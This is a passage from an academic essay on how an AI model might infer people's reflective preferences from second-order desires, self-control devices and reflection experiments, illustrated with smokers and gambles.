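Benkert and Netzer (2018), in *Informational Requirements of Nudging*, ask when an official could learn enough from people's choices to present their options in the best way. The official has to work out people's preferences and mistakes together, and for some kinds of mistake, no amount of choice data identifies the best presentation. So even a household assistant that leaves the decision to the smoker and only chooses how to word the question needs a model of her errors.

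### Whether there is a rational agent inside

Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference Purification and the Inner Rational Agent*, object to recovering preferences by removing errors. They think this treats a human being as a rational agent trapped inside a faulty psychological shell, and that psychology gives no reason to believe this agent exists. Someone in a cafeteria might take cake if it is at the front of the display and fruit if it isn't. Economists tend to assume that she really prefers one of them and that the display misleads her. But even with perfect attention, information and self-control, she might still feel like cake when she saw it. Her preference would then depend on the display even though she had made no error in reasoning to correct.

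The philosopher Daniel Hausman replied in *On the Econ Within* (2016) that economists can correct people's mistakes without believing in an inner agent. This seems right about false beliefs. The assistant can work out that the misinformed woman would quit if she knew her risk by relying on what she already values and a fact about smoking, and she doesn't need to have a consistent preference about everything else. Bernheim and Rangel's method avoids the objection by never assuming a true preference, but this is also why it often gives no answer.

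The objection is harder to answer for impatience. Alice does have one false belief, that she will walk past the donut store. If the machine corrected only that, she would see what Beth sees at the start and take the detour to the cafe, and nobody would have to decide whether impatience is an error. But if the machine waited until she was at the door of the donut store, she would have no false belief to correct. She knows that the donuts are in front of her and the cafe is 2 steps further on, and she prefers a donut, by 6 to 5.

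Full information therefore leads Alice to the cafe if she gets it at the start of her walk, and to a donut if she gets it at the door. An algorithm that infers she really prefers the cafe must also assume that her earlier view counts for more. In Beth's case the machine has other evidence, since she went out of her way to avoid acting on a desire she knew she would have.

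## Are second-order desires evidence of what people want on reflection?

Beth took the longer route to lunch because she didn't want a sudden desire for a donut to decide where she ate. Similarly, many smokers want cigarettes and wish they didn't. Philosophers call these wishes second-order desires, meaning desires about which desires to have or to act on. People have these desires before any calm year of thinking, so a machine might learn something about θ* from them that it can't learn from years of shopping data.

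### Two addicts and a physician

Harry Frankfurt, in *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971), compares two men with the same drug addiction. Both take the drug whenever the craving comes. One hates his addiction and tries everything he can think of to overcome it, without success. The other, whom Frankfurt calls a wanton, never asks himself whether he wants this craving to move him.

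The wanton may also want both to take the drug and to refrain, but he doesn't care which desire he acts on. The unwilling addict does care, and he wants to act on his desire to refrain. Frankfurt calls this kind of second-order desire a second-order volition, and he thinks such volitions are essential to being a person. They also explain how the unwilling addict can say that he takes the drug against his will, although the craving is his own.

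A second-order desire is not always a volition, because a person can want to have a desire without wanting to act on it. Frankfurt imagines a physician who treats addicts and would like to feel a desire for their drug so that he understands them better. He doesn't want to take it, and he may even make sure that he can't. An assistant that brought him the drug because he said he would like to want it would be making a bad mistake.

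A volition supports a firmer conclusion because, as Frankfurt points out, people can't want a desire to move them to action unless they already have that desire. So if a machine can establish that the unwilling addict wants to be moved by his desire not to take the drug, it can infer that he has that desire, which it couldn't infer from his drug-taking alone.

### Ranking one's own preferences

Richard Jeffrey's "Preference among Preferences" (The Journal of Philosophy, 1974) turned Frankfurt's idea into a question about rankings. Someone can prefer smoking to abstaining and also prefer to have the opposite preference.

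She can consistently prefer smoking and want to prefer abstaining, because her state of mind can be part of the result. This can look inconsistent because, if her preferences determine what she does, a preference for abstaining would make her abstain, which she now likes less than smoking. But suppose that smoking when she wants to is worth 5 to her, abstaining while she craves a cigarette is worth 2, and abstaining without a craving is worth 8. Today she would crave a cigarette if she abstained, so she smokes. She would still rather be someone who wants to abstain, because she would then abstain without a craving, which is worth more to her than smoking.

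All three numbers describe what she wants now, so if θ_now ranks futures that include her own cravings, an ordinary assistance game can represent her wish. Help that got her to abstain without craving would be worth 3 to her, and the assistant should provide it if its drawbacks add up to less than that. The assistant can work this out without a theory of reflection. The wish is a part of θ_now that her purchases don't reveal. Whether it is also evidence about θ* is a separate question.

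In 1977 the economist Amartya Sen suggested that people can rank different preference rankings. *An AGM Approach to Revising Preferences* (Haret and Wallner, 2021) lists his work on moral commitment among the sources of the idea that some preferences are about other preferences. For example, a smoker could rank cigarettes, nicotine gum and nothing in six ways. Of these six rankings, she might most like to have the one she would be proud of, then the one that is best for her health, and the one she acts on might come fourth. An assistant that knew how she ordered the six would know which improvements she would settle for, as well as the one she would like most.

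In *Preference Pollution* (2001), David George argued that markets are much better at supplying what people want than at giving them the wants they would like to have. A shop earns the same from a smoker whether or not she wishes she didn't crave cigarettes. An assistant rewarded for matching her purchases gets the same reward either way.

### A present trace of θ*

A second-order desire could plausibly be an early sign of θ*, because forming one requires a person to step back from a craving and judge it, which is a small part of what philosophers mean by reflection. Second-order desires may also be steadier than the wants they concern. *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences* (Ashton and Franklin, 2022) gives the example of a fast-food restaurant, which may change what people want to eat right now but not their wish to be healthy.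 (A meta-preference is any preference about one's own preferences.) The paper adds that a chronic illness might change even that wish. Steadiness alone is weak evidence, though, because prejudices are steady too.

Second-order desires would help a machine by letting it split θ_now into two parts: c, what the person wants, and m, what they wish they wanted. The machine learns c from years of purchases, so it infers P(θ* | c). If it also learns m from other evidence, it infers P(θ* | c, m) instead.

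The two designers from the shopping example show the difference. After unlimited purchases, one designer's machine put the probability that a smoker would quit on reflection at 0.10, while the machine of the other, who was thinking of addiction, put it at 0.64. Suppose both designers now assume that 70 percent of smokers who would quit on reflection wish they didn't want to smoke, compared with 20 percent of those who would keep smoking. Learning that a man has this wish multiplies the odds that he would quit by 3.5, which raises the probabilities to 0.28 and 0.86. Learning that he doesn't have it multiplies the odds by 0.3/0.8, which lowers the original probabilities to 0.04 and 0.40.

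This is an improvement, because the machine whose designer was thinking of addiction now cancels only the orders of smokers who wish they didn't want cigarettes, instead of every smoker's order. The two machines also respond to the wish in the same direction, which they didn't do with purchases. But still only one of them cancels the order of a man who has the wish. The figures of 70 and 20 percent are also a new part of the model of reflection, and no number of observed wishes can check them.

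Li (2021), in *Free Will and Machines*, an unpublished essay, argues that a machine can't infer what people would want on reflection. If it learns from behavior, it can learn about only the desires that people act on, so it will conclude that an addict simply wants his drug. That seems too strong, because Frankfurt's unwilling addict, unlike the wanton, keeps trying to stop, and his visits to a clinic would be evidence of that. Li also considers a machine that asks people about their second-order desires, but objects that it could never find out about all of them. That is true, but it could still ask about particular ones, such as whether a smoker wants to be free of the desire for cigarettes.

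### Why the higher desire should win

Even if the machine is certain that a smoker wishes she didn't want cigarettes, it needs a reason to give that wish more weight than the craving. In *Free Agency*, Watson (1975) objects that a second-order volition is itself only a desire, so it just adds one more to the conflict. He adds that people can be as indifferent to their second-order desires as the wanton is to his ordinary ones.

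Appealing to a higher-order desire doesn't settle what a person would want on reflection, because there may be another desire above it. A woman may want to smoke, wish she didn't want to, and also wish she could stop feeling bad about it. An assistant that always followed her highest-order desire would cancel her cigarette order when it learned of the second desire, then renew it when it learned of the third. After a year of calm reflection, she might quit smoking or stop feeling guilty about it.

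Frankfurt recognized that the series of higher-order desires could in theory go on forever, but he thought people end it by committing themselves. If a man wholeheartedly wants to be moved by his desire to concentrate on his work, nobody needs to ask whether he wants to want that, because he has decided that the question is closed. Watson replies that this is arbitrary if commitment only means refusing to go further. If the commitment itself is what matters, people can commit directly to doing their work, and the higher orders of desire have no role.

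That objection to ranking desires by their order seems right to me, but there is still a good explanation of why second-order desires are informative.

Watson thinks that people usually start by asking which course of action is best, rather than which of their desires they want to act on. A smoker judges that she would be better off without cigarettes, and her wish not to want them follows from that judgment.

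Watson therefore separates desiring something from valuing it. A squash player who is losing badly may want to smash his opponent in the face with the racquet without seeing anything good in doing so. For Watson, people's values are the principles and ends that they would say, in "a cool and non-self-deceptive moment", make up a good and defensible life.

If Watson is right, a machine should treat a second-order desire as a sign of an underlying judgment and try to find out what that judgment is. It could ask the smoker why she wishes she didn't want cigarettes. It should also choose carefully when to ask, because Watson notes that some desires affect people's judgment only while they last. A craving can convince someone that a cigarette is worth it, although they thought otherwise an hour before and will again an hour later.

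Watson admits that behavior won't easily distinguish valuing from desiring, because people try to get what they want in either case. His definition also contains a small reflection procedure, so someone has to decide what counts as a cool moment and whether the smoker is deceiving herself in it.

### Wishes that come from shame

Some second-order desires come from upbringing or pressure. Watson describes people raised to believe that divorce is always wrong, who may still feel guilty at the thought of it even when they see no reason to stay married. He also imagines a man who thinks his sexual desires are the work of the devil. That man's wish to be rid of them could be strong and steady, but he might drop it if he thought freely about where it came from. Frankfurt allows for such cases, noting that people can form second-order volitions capriciously, without seriously considering what is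 at stake.

Mark Twain's Huckleberry Finn is a harder case. Huck helps Jim escape from slavery, although he grew up believing that this is stealing and thinks himself wicked for doing it. The philosopher Nomy Arpaly reads Huck as acting well despite his mistaken moral judgment, because he responds to Jim as a fellow human being. An assistant guided by Huck's condemnation of his own motives would have helped return Jim to slavery.

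Watson's account has the same problem, because in a cool moment Huck would probably have stated the principles he was taught. If he would have rejected those principles after meeting more people and thinking for longer, his θ* matches what he did and conflicts with what he thought he should want.

What a machine should infer from a smoker's wish not to smoke depends on where such wishes come from. If they mostly come from thinking about smoking, and 70 percent of smokers who would quit on reflection have the wish compared with 20 percent of those who would keep smoking, the wish raises the estimate that he would quit from 0.64 to 0.86. In a family that shames every smoker, 90 percent of both groups might have the wish, and the estimate would stay at 0.64. If the people most prone to shame are mostly contented smokers, so that 30 percent of those who would quit have the wish and 60 percent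 of those who would keep smoking do, it lowers the estimate to 0.47. Because that is below one half, an assistant that earned 1 for matching θ* would renew the order, which it would not have done without the wish.

If the man's wish fades whenever he is away from his family, it probably came from them. But people can carry shame for life, so a wish that persists when he is alone might also have come from his family.

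### Paying for fewer options

People also show second-order desires by limiting what they can do later. *Temptation and Self-Control* (Gul and Pesendorfer, 2001) formalizes this using preferences over menus, where a menu is the set of options a person will have to choose from. If nothing tempts a person, a menu is worth as much to them as its best option, so an extra option can't make it worse. Someone who would pay to have an option removed must therefore be tempted by something.

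Gul and Pesendorfer give each option two numbers. One, u, is how good the option is from the standpoint of someone choosing in advance, and the other, v, is how tempting it is when it is available. The value of a menu is

V = max(u + v) − max(v),

with both maximums taken over the options on the menu. The person picks the option with the highest u + v, and pays a cost for any stronger temptation that they resist.

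Suppose abstaining has u = 5 and v = 0, and smoking has u = 2 and v = 2. A house without cigarettes is worth 5 to this woman. In a house with cigarettes she would still abstain, since u + v is 5 for abstaining and 4 for smoking, but the house is worth only 5 − 2 = 3 because resisting is unpleasant. She would pay up to 2 to keep cigarettes out. An assistant that saw only what she consumed couldn't tell her from someone who had never been tempted. If the v of smoking were 4, she would give in, since u + v would be 6 for smoking and 5 for abstaining. The house with cigarettes would be worth 6 − 4 = 2, and she would pay up to 3 to keep them out.

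Hunt Allcott, Matthew Gentzkow and Lena Song studied a similar choice in *Digital Addiction* (2022), a randomized field experiment on phone use. They gave some participants a tool for setting daily time limits on their apps. Participants with the tool spent substantially less time on those apps, which suggests that they had been using them more than they wanted to. The researchers also concluded that people are partly unaware of their self-control problems. If so, a person who sets no limit isn't necessarily content with their phone use.

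### Whether a limit shows reflection

Setting a limit on phone use is better evidence than saying one wants to use the phone less, because the person gives something up to do it. But the limit still reflects what the person wants at the moment of setting it. In Gul and Pesendorfer's model, u is a present ranking, and the person who chooses the menu hasn't reflected any more than the person who later chooses from it. Calling the evening's phone use a failure of self-control means siding with the person's earlier view, as in the case of Alice at the donut store.

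A limit someone sets in advance isn't always wiser than what she wants later. Someone who limits a messaging app to thirty minutes may have forgotten that her sister usually writes at night, or may have set the limit because an article made her feel guilty. Even Frankfurt's wanton could throw away his drugs if his desire to refrain happened to be stronger in the morning. That would show that he had conflicting desires, but not that he cared which of them won.

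What a person does and feels after setting a limit can help to separate these cases. If she keeps the limit after living with it for a month, she is no longer guessing what it is like. It would be stronger evidence if she were glad of the limit in the evening, while it was stopping her, because she would then favor it even when tempted to break it. If she set a limit every morning and resented it every night, the machine would have found a conflict between two current preferences, and it would need some further reason to favor the morning's.

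Even a limit she approves of at every hour gives the machine evidence of her present values. The smoker who became more concerned about dying early after the birth of a grandchild had not wanted to quit before then, and would not have paid to keep cigarettes out of the house.

### When accepting a wish creates a cycle

Suppose the assistant decides to act on a smoker's second-order desire. It can't simply add the desire to everything else she wants, because the result may be inconsistent. Haret and Wallner, who study how to revise a ranking after accepting a new preference, show how this inconsistency arises.

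Suppose she currently ranks cigarettes above nicotine gum, and gum above going without. She wishes she ranked going without above cigarettes, and the assistant adopts that comparison but keeps the other two. The combined ranking puts going without above cigarettes, cigarettes above gum, and gum above going without, so whichever option the assistant chooses, another ranks higher.

Cigars cause no trouble, since they come last either way. To remove the cycle, the assistant has to give up at least one of two old comparisons:

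- If it keeps "cigarettes above gum", the new ranking is nothing, cigarettes, gum, cigars, and it buys nothing.
- If it keeps "gum above nothing", the new ranking is gum, nothing, cigarettes, cigars, and it buys gum.

Haret and Wallner's method uses a ranking of the comparisons to decide which one to keep. The assistant starts with the accepted preference and every old comparison that isn't part of a cycle. It then goes through the rest in order of importance, adding each one unless it would create a cycle. If she holds both comparisons equally firmly, the assistant gives up both and no longer knows how gum compares with either cigarettes or nothing.

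So the assistant can't decide what to buy from her wish not to prefer cigarettes alone. It also needs to know which of her old preferences she would rather keep, which is another preference about preferences. It could learn this by watching her. If she gives up cigarettes and takes up gum, she acts as if her preference for gum over nothing mattered more to her than her preference for cigarettes over gum. Haret and Wallner prove that any method of revising preferences that meets certain conditions gives the same results as following a ranking of preferences like this one.

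Their method takes the new preference as given, from a source with authority. It shows how to obey the wish consistently but does not answer Watson's question of why the wish should have that authority. It also assumes that the assistant has translated the wish correctly. The physician who wanted to want the drug would not accept "taking the drug is better than not taking it" as a translation of that wish.

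### Combining everything a person prefers

Stuart Armstrong, who proved with Mindermann that behavior alone can't reveal preferences, has proposed a way around that result in which meta-preferences play a large part. In a 2019 podcast interview for the Future of Life Institute, *Synthesizing a human's preferences into a utility function with Stuart Armstrong*, he suggests looking for preferences in people's mental models, where they label imagined outcomes as good or bad. For example, someone going to the cinema may imagine the evening with and without a friend, and prefer to invite the friend. Armstrong calls this a partial preference because it covers a small piece of the world and ignores the rest.

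The machine would combine these pieces into one utility function, which gives a number to every outcome. By default, it would add up preferences about the world, such as wanting the economy to grow. It would combine preferences about one's own identity, such as wanting to believe only what is true, so as not to lose too much of any one.

The rule for combining preferences can change which plan ranks higher. Suppose one plan scores 10 on one preference and 1 on another, and a second plan scores 5 on both. Adding the scores favors the first plan, 11 to 10. Judging each plan by its lower score, an extreme way of protecting every preference, favors the second, 5 to 1. A person with strong views about how to combine preferences could override these defaults.

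Armstrong argues that reflective equilibrium, in which all of a person's preferences and meta-preferences agree, is too easy to reach to be what the machine looks for. A person who cared about only one thing would be in equilibrium, so pushing people toward consistency also pushes them toward simpler preferences, and very different people could end up with much the same ones. A smoker who resolved her conflicts by caring only about her health would be consistent, but she might have lost a good deal that mattered to her.

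Armstrong's target is therefore mostly a tidied version of θ_now. It doesn't require predicting a long process of reflection, so it needs much less of a model of reflection. But the designer has to choose the defaults, which matter most for people without strong meta-preferences. Armstrong regards contradictions as relatively easy to handle. He thinks the hard part is that people have no preferences about many situations they have never considered, and he would rather not take the world too far into such situations.

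### Guilty pleasures

Ashton and Franklin want recommender systems, the programs that choose what to show people online, to learn meta-preferences too. Someone can enjoy a film and wish they didn't, or dislike exercise and wish they liked it. A system that learns only from clicks can't distinguish these people from those who are happy with their tastes.

Ashton and Franklin mainly argue that a system can't tell welcome changes of taste from unwelcome ones without knowing people's second-order desires. One of them dislikes mushrooms but would like to enjoy them, because he feels he is missing out. Some proposals would penalize a recommender for causing changes in taste that would not have happened without it or under random recommendations. Such a rule could stop it from helping him. But Ashton and Franklin also note that having a guilty pleasure doesn't imply wanting to be rid of it. So a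 machine that has found one still has to ask whether the person wants help.

Ashton and Franklin suggest that if a system could predict how a recommendation would change someone, it could ask for their consent first, somewhat as film ratings warn viewers. It could also tell people what it has inferred about them. If it told a user that they liked 1970s musicals and the user disagreed, it could treat those viewings as an anomaly. Both ideas are plausible, but Ashton and Franklin haven't tested them, and asking for consent requires predicting preference changes, which may be hard. They also concede that a system might first change people's meta-preferences and then get their consent to other changes.

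Li's essay proposes a simpler safeguard, making sure that people can always act on a new second-order desire. Even if a news app had inferred with high confidence that a reader preferred liberal articles, it would still choose 1 in 20 articles without regard to that preference. If she came to wish that she read more conservative news, she could start clicking on it, and the app would detect the change. The safeguard requires no knowledge of her meta-preferences, but it helps only people who manage to act on them.

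### Who chooses the reflection

So far, this section has treated second-order desires as evidence of where reflection would lead. Franklin and colleagues argue that the conditions for reflection are themselves meta-preferences. If so, meta-preferences also partly define θ*.

If that is right, a machine has to distinguish two kinds of statement. A smoker's "I wish I didn't want cigarettes" is evidence about what she would want on reflection, while "I trust what I decide when I'm rested and have talked to my sister" is about how to reflect. If her own view settles the procedure, then the second statement helps define θ* for her, and the machine can't treat it as a prediction that might turn out false.

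Suppose that a smoker would quit with probability 0.8 after a restful weekend considering the facts, and with probability 0.3 after a week with friends who smoke. A designer who gave the two procedures equal weight would estimate the probability that she would quit at 0.55, and nothing about her could show that the weights were wrong. If θ* depends on the procedure she would choose, each weight becomes the probability that she would choose that procedure. When she says that she trusts her judgment after a restful weekend, the machine might raise the weight on the weekend to 0.9, and the estimate becomes 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.75.

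The argument is less convincing for some conditions than for others. A philosopher's preference for full information doesn't show that the condition gets its force from anyone's preference. Sobel's argument about false impressions supports the condition separately, even for a smoker who would rather not know her risk. On the view of Franklin and colleagues, her reluctance would count toward the definition of θ*, and an assistant might renew her cigarette order even though it knew that the facts would make her quit. On Sobel's view, the assistant would be acting on a mistaken preference.

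Nobody has offered a comparable reason, one that applies to everyone, for reflecting calmly or alone, hearing the arguments in a particular order, or giving feelings a particular weight. In these cases the person's own view is probably the best available basis for a choice. Her view could also settle how she learns the facts, which the demand for full information doesn't specify.

People may choose a procedure because they can guess its result. A smoker who wants to go on smoking has a reason to trust the week with her friends, and one who wants to quit has a reason to trust the weekend. Reflection would then add nothing to what each of them already wanted. Enoch makes the same complaint about designers who pick the procedure that gives the answer they like. The smoker has more right than a designer to choose this way, but the result is hardly evidence that she has learned anything.

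Franklin and colleagues add in a footnote that a weak meta-preference should not automatically override a strong ordinary preference. This is sensible, but it requires a way to compare their strengths. If strength means influence on behavior, the unwilling addict's craving is stronger than his wish to be free of it, since he takes the drug every time. Watson distinguishes what people want most strongly from what they value most because of cases like this. A machine that used his distinction would again have to decide which moments to ask about.

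People also have preferences about how their preferences change, which Franklin and colleagues call preference-change preferences. They give learning and deliberate character-building as examples of processes people tend to accept, and subliminal influence as one they don't. A smoker, for example, may have a view on whether she wants a machine to predict what she would decide or would rather have the time and the facts to decide for herself.

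## Can people be asked to reflect instead of having their reflection predicted?

If a smoker takes the time to reflect and decides for herself, the assistant's hardest problem goes away, because nobody has to specify P(θ_now | θ*). Suppose a designer defines θ* as what she wants after a restful weekend considering the facts. If she spends such a weekend, her θ_now on Monday morning is her θ*. The human in the game then observes the reward parameter, as the 2016 definition requires, and the assistant can learn it from her shopping with an ordinary human model.

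A weekend of reflection is a burden, though, so the assistant needs a reason to suggest it. In the shopping example, one designer's machine estimated a probability of 0.64 that a man who smokes would quit on reflection. The expected value of cancelling his order now is 0.64. If he reflects first, the expected value is 1 minus the burden of the weekend, so reflecting is better as long as that burden is below 0.36. The other designer's machine put the probability at 0.10. The expected value of renewing the order is then 0.90, so the machine would suggest the weekend only if the burden were below 0.10. Even an assistant that prefers to let people reflect therefore needs a rough model of reflection to decide when to interrupt them.

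### Learning from people who have reflected

Nobody can take a weekend off before every order, so it would also help an assistant to use what other people concluded. The share of smokers who want to quit after the procedure can replace the designer's guess, and asking people both before and after the weekend can give finer estimates. In the last section, designers had to assume how many smokers in each group wish they didn't want cigarettes. Researchers could instead ask smokers on Friday whether they have this wish, and on Monday whether they want to quit. If 43 of the 50 people with the wish want to quit, and 20 of the 50 without it, the machine can use 0.86 and 0.40 as the probabilities that similar smokers would want to quit after the weekend.

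Counts of people who change their answers after reflection need a comparison group. Suppose nobody changes their mind, but people carelessly give the wrong answer one time in ten. If they are asked twice, 2 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 18 percent of them will give different answers. To separate reflection from carelessness, researchers have to ask another group the same question twice without having them reflect in between.

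### Reconsidering a retirement plan

Economists have run the closest experiments, mostly with gambles, where they have clear ideas about what counts as an inconsistent choice. *Reconsidering Risk Aversion* (Benjamin, Fontana and Kimball, 2020) assumes, drawing partly on Railton and Smith, that people's reconsidered choices are closer to what they would choose with full deliberation and no errors in thinking.

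They asked 596 Cornell students to imagine investing for retirement and to make 37 choices between safer and riskier plans. Many of the choices were the same choice in a different form. For example, a student might see a plan as a tree with two coin tosses in a row, and later as a single gamble with the same final odds. A computer then showed the students pairs of their choices. When a pair didn't match, it asked whether it made sense to choose differently in the two situations. The students could change either choice, both or neither. About half of the pairs were already consistent and served as a comparison.

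Among the 237 students who returned for a second session two to four weeks later, the prompt led to a consistent pair of choices 46 percent of the time. When the choices already agreed, the students changed them only 1.9 percent of the time, so they weren't just reacting to being asked. By the end of the second session, the share of possible inconsistencies that occurred had fallen from 22.4 to 8.4 percent.

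One kind of inconsistency didn't decline. Some students chose differently at a later stage of the plan depending on whether they had turned down a safe option earlier. They did so in 13.9 percent of cases at the start and 14.2 percent at the end. Benjamin and colleagues suggest that some people may really want to choose this way.

The direction of the changes is harder to establish. Students moved slightly toward riskier plans. But Benjamin and colleagues also fitted a model that let students' attitudes to risk shift over the experiment and counted everything else as random error. In that model, the average attitude didn't detectably change, while the variance of the error fell by about 70 percent. On that reading, reflection mostly removed noise. The model assumes that any departure from a standard theory of consistent choice is an error, so the analysis couldn't have shown that students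 had good reasons to depart from it.

The students' own explanations are more mixed. Of those who revised a choice, 45.7 percent said they had made a mistake the first time, and 38.4 percent said that answering all the questions had changed what they wanted. Benjamin and colleagues treat both answers as endorsing consistency. The difference matters to a designer because the second answer might mean that a student's goals changed, which correcting errors would not have predicted.

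The improvement partly wore off. The number of circular preferences, in which a student prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, fell more within a session than any other measure. The average student had 1.1 of these at the start of the first session and 0.1 at the end, then 0.8 at the start of the second session two to four weeks later and 0.2 at the end. The students seem to have lost most of the habit of checking for circles. They hadn't just forgotten their revised answers, because most of them faced different sums of money the second time.

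The two sessions also test whether students who reflect twice reach the same choices. Among students who faced the same sums both times, 72.5 percent of initial choices matched across the two sessions, compared with 77.7 percent of final choices. Reflection therefore made the choices more consistent, but more than a fifth of the reconsidered choices still differed within a month. Some of those differences may come from students who didn't mind which plan they got. But if a designer defined θ* as what a person wants at the end of one session, a student's θ* would often have differed between the two sessions.

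### Choosing the rule as well as the choice

In that experiment, economists, not the students, decided which choices ought to match. In *When Choices Are Mistakes*, Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022) let people first say which principles they wanted to follow. Their 110 participants, mostly undergraduates at Ohio State University, saw six rules for choosing between gambles. For each one, they could let the rule choose for them or choose themselves. Under one rule, transitivity, someone who picks A over B and B over C should pick A over C. Under another, dominance, a person should take the gamble that, for any sum of money, has the better chance of paying more than that sum. Under a third, independence, mixing two gambles with the same third gamble shouldn't change which of the two a person prefers.

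About 85 percent of the participants wanted each rule. Nielsen and Rehbeck also offered the opposite of each rule, such as picking C over A in the transitivity example, and only about 10 percent wanted those. Then the participants chose between gambles for real money. Those who had asked for a rule broke it about as often as those who hadn't. Whenever someone's choices broke a rule they had asked for, the computer showed them the rule and the choices, and let them change the choices, drop the rule or leave the conflict alone.

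| Rule that the choices broke | Left the conflict | Dropped the rule | Changed the choices to fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| All six rules | 37% | 13% | 47% |
| Transitivity | 17% | 5% | 66% |
| Dominance | 49% | 21% | 29% |
| Independence | 47% | 16% | 34% |
| Opposites of the six rules | 33% | 35% | 20% |

(The rows don't add up to 100 because a few people changed their choices in ways that still broke the rule, or changed both.)

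When people resolved a conflict between their choices and one of the six rules, they sided with the rule about four times in five. Nielsen and Rehbeck conclude that many of the broken rules were mistakes by the participants' own standards. This is a better basis for calling a choice a mistake than an economist's opinion, because each person supplied both the principle and the choice that conflicted with it. The exercise is also a small version of what Watson called valuing, since people could say which principles they stood by and then see whether they had acted on them.

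However, a fifth of the conflicts with the absurd rules ended with people changing their choices to fit the absurd rule, which gives some idea of how many revisions come from a wish to be tidy or to please the experimenter. The problem was worse in a shorter online version with 500 participants. People who broke the independence rule and people who broke its opposite each changed their choices to fit the rule they had broken in 31 percent of cases. Nielsen and Rehbeck put this down to less attentive participants. If an AI company asked its users to reflect, those users would be much more like the online sample than like students in a laboratory.

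Careful thinkers didn't side with the rule more often, either. The online participants took a test of how well they resist an answer that comes to mind quickly but is wrong. Those who scored below average changed their choices to fit the independence rule about twice as often as they dropped the rule, while those who scored above average were about equally likely to do either. Some of the low scorers may have been deferring to the rule without understanding it.

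### When the procedure changes, so does the answer

Herweg, Hippel and colleagues (2026) suspected in *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk* that the absurd rules had made the sensible ones look better than they were, and that nothing on the screen had reminded people why they might want to break a rule. One of their gambles shows a possible reason. A computer draws a number, and the four columns give the chance of each outcome and what each option pays in euros.

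| | 18% | 20% | 42% | 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Option A | 0 | 30 | 9 | 0 |
| Option B | 9 | 9 | 0 | 30 |

Option A pays nothing 38 percent of the time, and option B pays nothing 42 percent of the time. Both pay 30 euros 20 percent of the time. Under the dominance rule, A is therefore the better choice. But if the last column comes up, someone who took A gets nothing when they could have had 30 euros, and a person who hates that kind of regret might knowingly take B. In an earlier experiment with a third of these sums in pounds, 42 percent of 90 people chose B.

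Herweg and colleagues ran their main experiment in Bonn with 237 people. They left out the absurd rules, called the remaining four "choice assistants", and described each pair of gambles so that people could see what they would have won with the other option. People initially wanted a given rule only 61 percent of the time, but everyone then reviewed all of their choices on each rule at once, whether or not they had wanted it. About a quarter of the results were clear cases of someone breaking a rule either by mistake or deliberately. In 70 percent of these cases, the person broke the rule deliberately, meaning that they kept their choices and ended up rejecting the rule. The other 30 percent were mistakes.

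The two results aren't exactly comparable, because Nielsen and Rehbeck offered revisions only to people who had endorsed the rule. Still, both teams used the same basic idea, recruited mostly students and paid real money, yet one concluded that most clear cases were mistakes and the other that most were deliberate. Neither procedure is obviously the biased one, because showing people what they might regret gives them relevant information but also suggests a reason they may not have had.

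Older experiments had the same trouble. According to the review by Benjamin and colleagues, Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky gave participants in 1974 one argument for the independence rule and one against it. People rated the argument against it as more compelling, even though most of them had chosen as the rule requires in one of the two problems. But when the decision theorist Kenneth MacCrimmon discussed similar rules face to face with business executives in 1968, most of their choices came to fit the rules, though later researchers worried that he had nudged them.

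All of these designers had to decide what a reflecting person should see. *Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) argues that preferences alone can't settle such questions, because any attempt to correct preferences for "full information" needs an outside judgment about what counts as full. The experiments support this argument, since their designers had to make that judgment themselves. Asking people to reflect replaces a guess about the result with an observation, but the designer still chooses the procedure.

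### Reflecting in company

The people in these experiments thought alone, about money, for an hour or so. James Fishkin, a political scientist at Stanford University, has spent decades organizing longer deliberation among groups. *Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?* (2021), which he wrote with colleagues, describes a 2019 meeting where more than 500 voters from across the United States spent a long weekend discussing five major political issues. A comparison group that did not attend answered the same questions as the participants before and after the meeting.

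The voters who attended changed their views a good deal, and Republicans and Democrats moved closer together on policy and in how they felt about each other. A model of reflection requires this kind of before-and-after evidence, and here it covers questions that matter more to people than a pension gamble. The comparison group rules out the possibility that everyone's views were drifting anyway.

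In *Can Deliberation Have Lasting Effects?* (2024), Fishkin and other colleagues report that about a year later the participants still differed from the comparison group in how they intended to vote and how they did vote. They explain this mostly by an increase in political engagement, which the weekend seems to have prompted. This explanation makes the lasting change harder to read as a discovery of what the participants had wanted all along.

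It is also unclear how much can be learned about one person's θ* from a group result. A voter who spends a weekend with strangers may learn facts and hear reasons that she would accept on her own. She may also move toward the others' views because disagreeing with them is unpleasant. The designer has to decide whether that pressure is part of good reflection, and on the smoker's question it would matter a great deal who else was in the group.

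### Reflection before giving feedback to an AI

Most AI systems already learn from people's judgments, but those judgments are usually quick. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare or rate a language model's answers. A second model learns to predict their ratings, and developers train the language model to score well with it. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that many of these ratings reflect no settled preference. They draw on decades of survey research, including a 1964 study in which people's answers to the same political questions were only weakly related from one time to the next.

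Ghafouri and colleagues distinguish people who have no view but answer to be cooperative from people who form a view on the spot from whatever considerations come to mind. In both cases the answer may change with the wording or order of the questions, so the researchers suggest asking annotators the same question again, at another time or in other words. When they removed the least consistent annotators from existing data, the majority's verdict on whether something was harmful changed for 18.6 percent of prompts, and the average rating moved by 13.2 points on a 100-point scale.

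This means that before-and-after evidence may have no "before". A person with no view about how a robot should treat other robots will appear to change her mind when she forms one. But consistency over time is an awkward filter for reflective preferences. A smoker who wants to smoke in March and, after thinking hard, wants to quit in June fails the test, as does someone who answers at random. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend excluding or discounting people with no real view, but a designer aiming at θ* would need to keep the smoker and couldn't distinguish her from the random answerer by their answers alone.

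*Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment* (Blair, Larson and Law, 2025) tries to help people form a view before the machine learns from it. In the main study, 21 people watched a simple simulation in which an agent collects apples near other agents' orchards, and decided when it was behaving respectfully. Each person commented on a few examples. A language model then guessed which features they were judging by, suggested others they might have overlooked, and asked for their views on these and on a case it was unsure of. Nine other people did the same for dilemmas in which a self-driving car has to choose whom to endanger.

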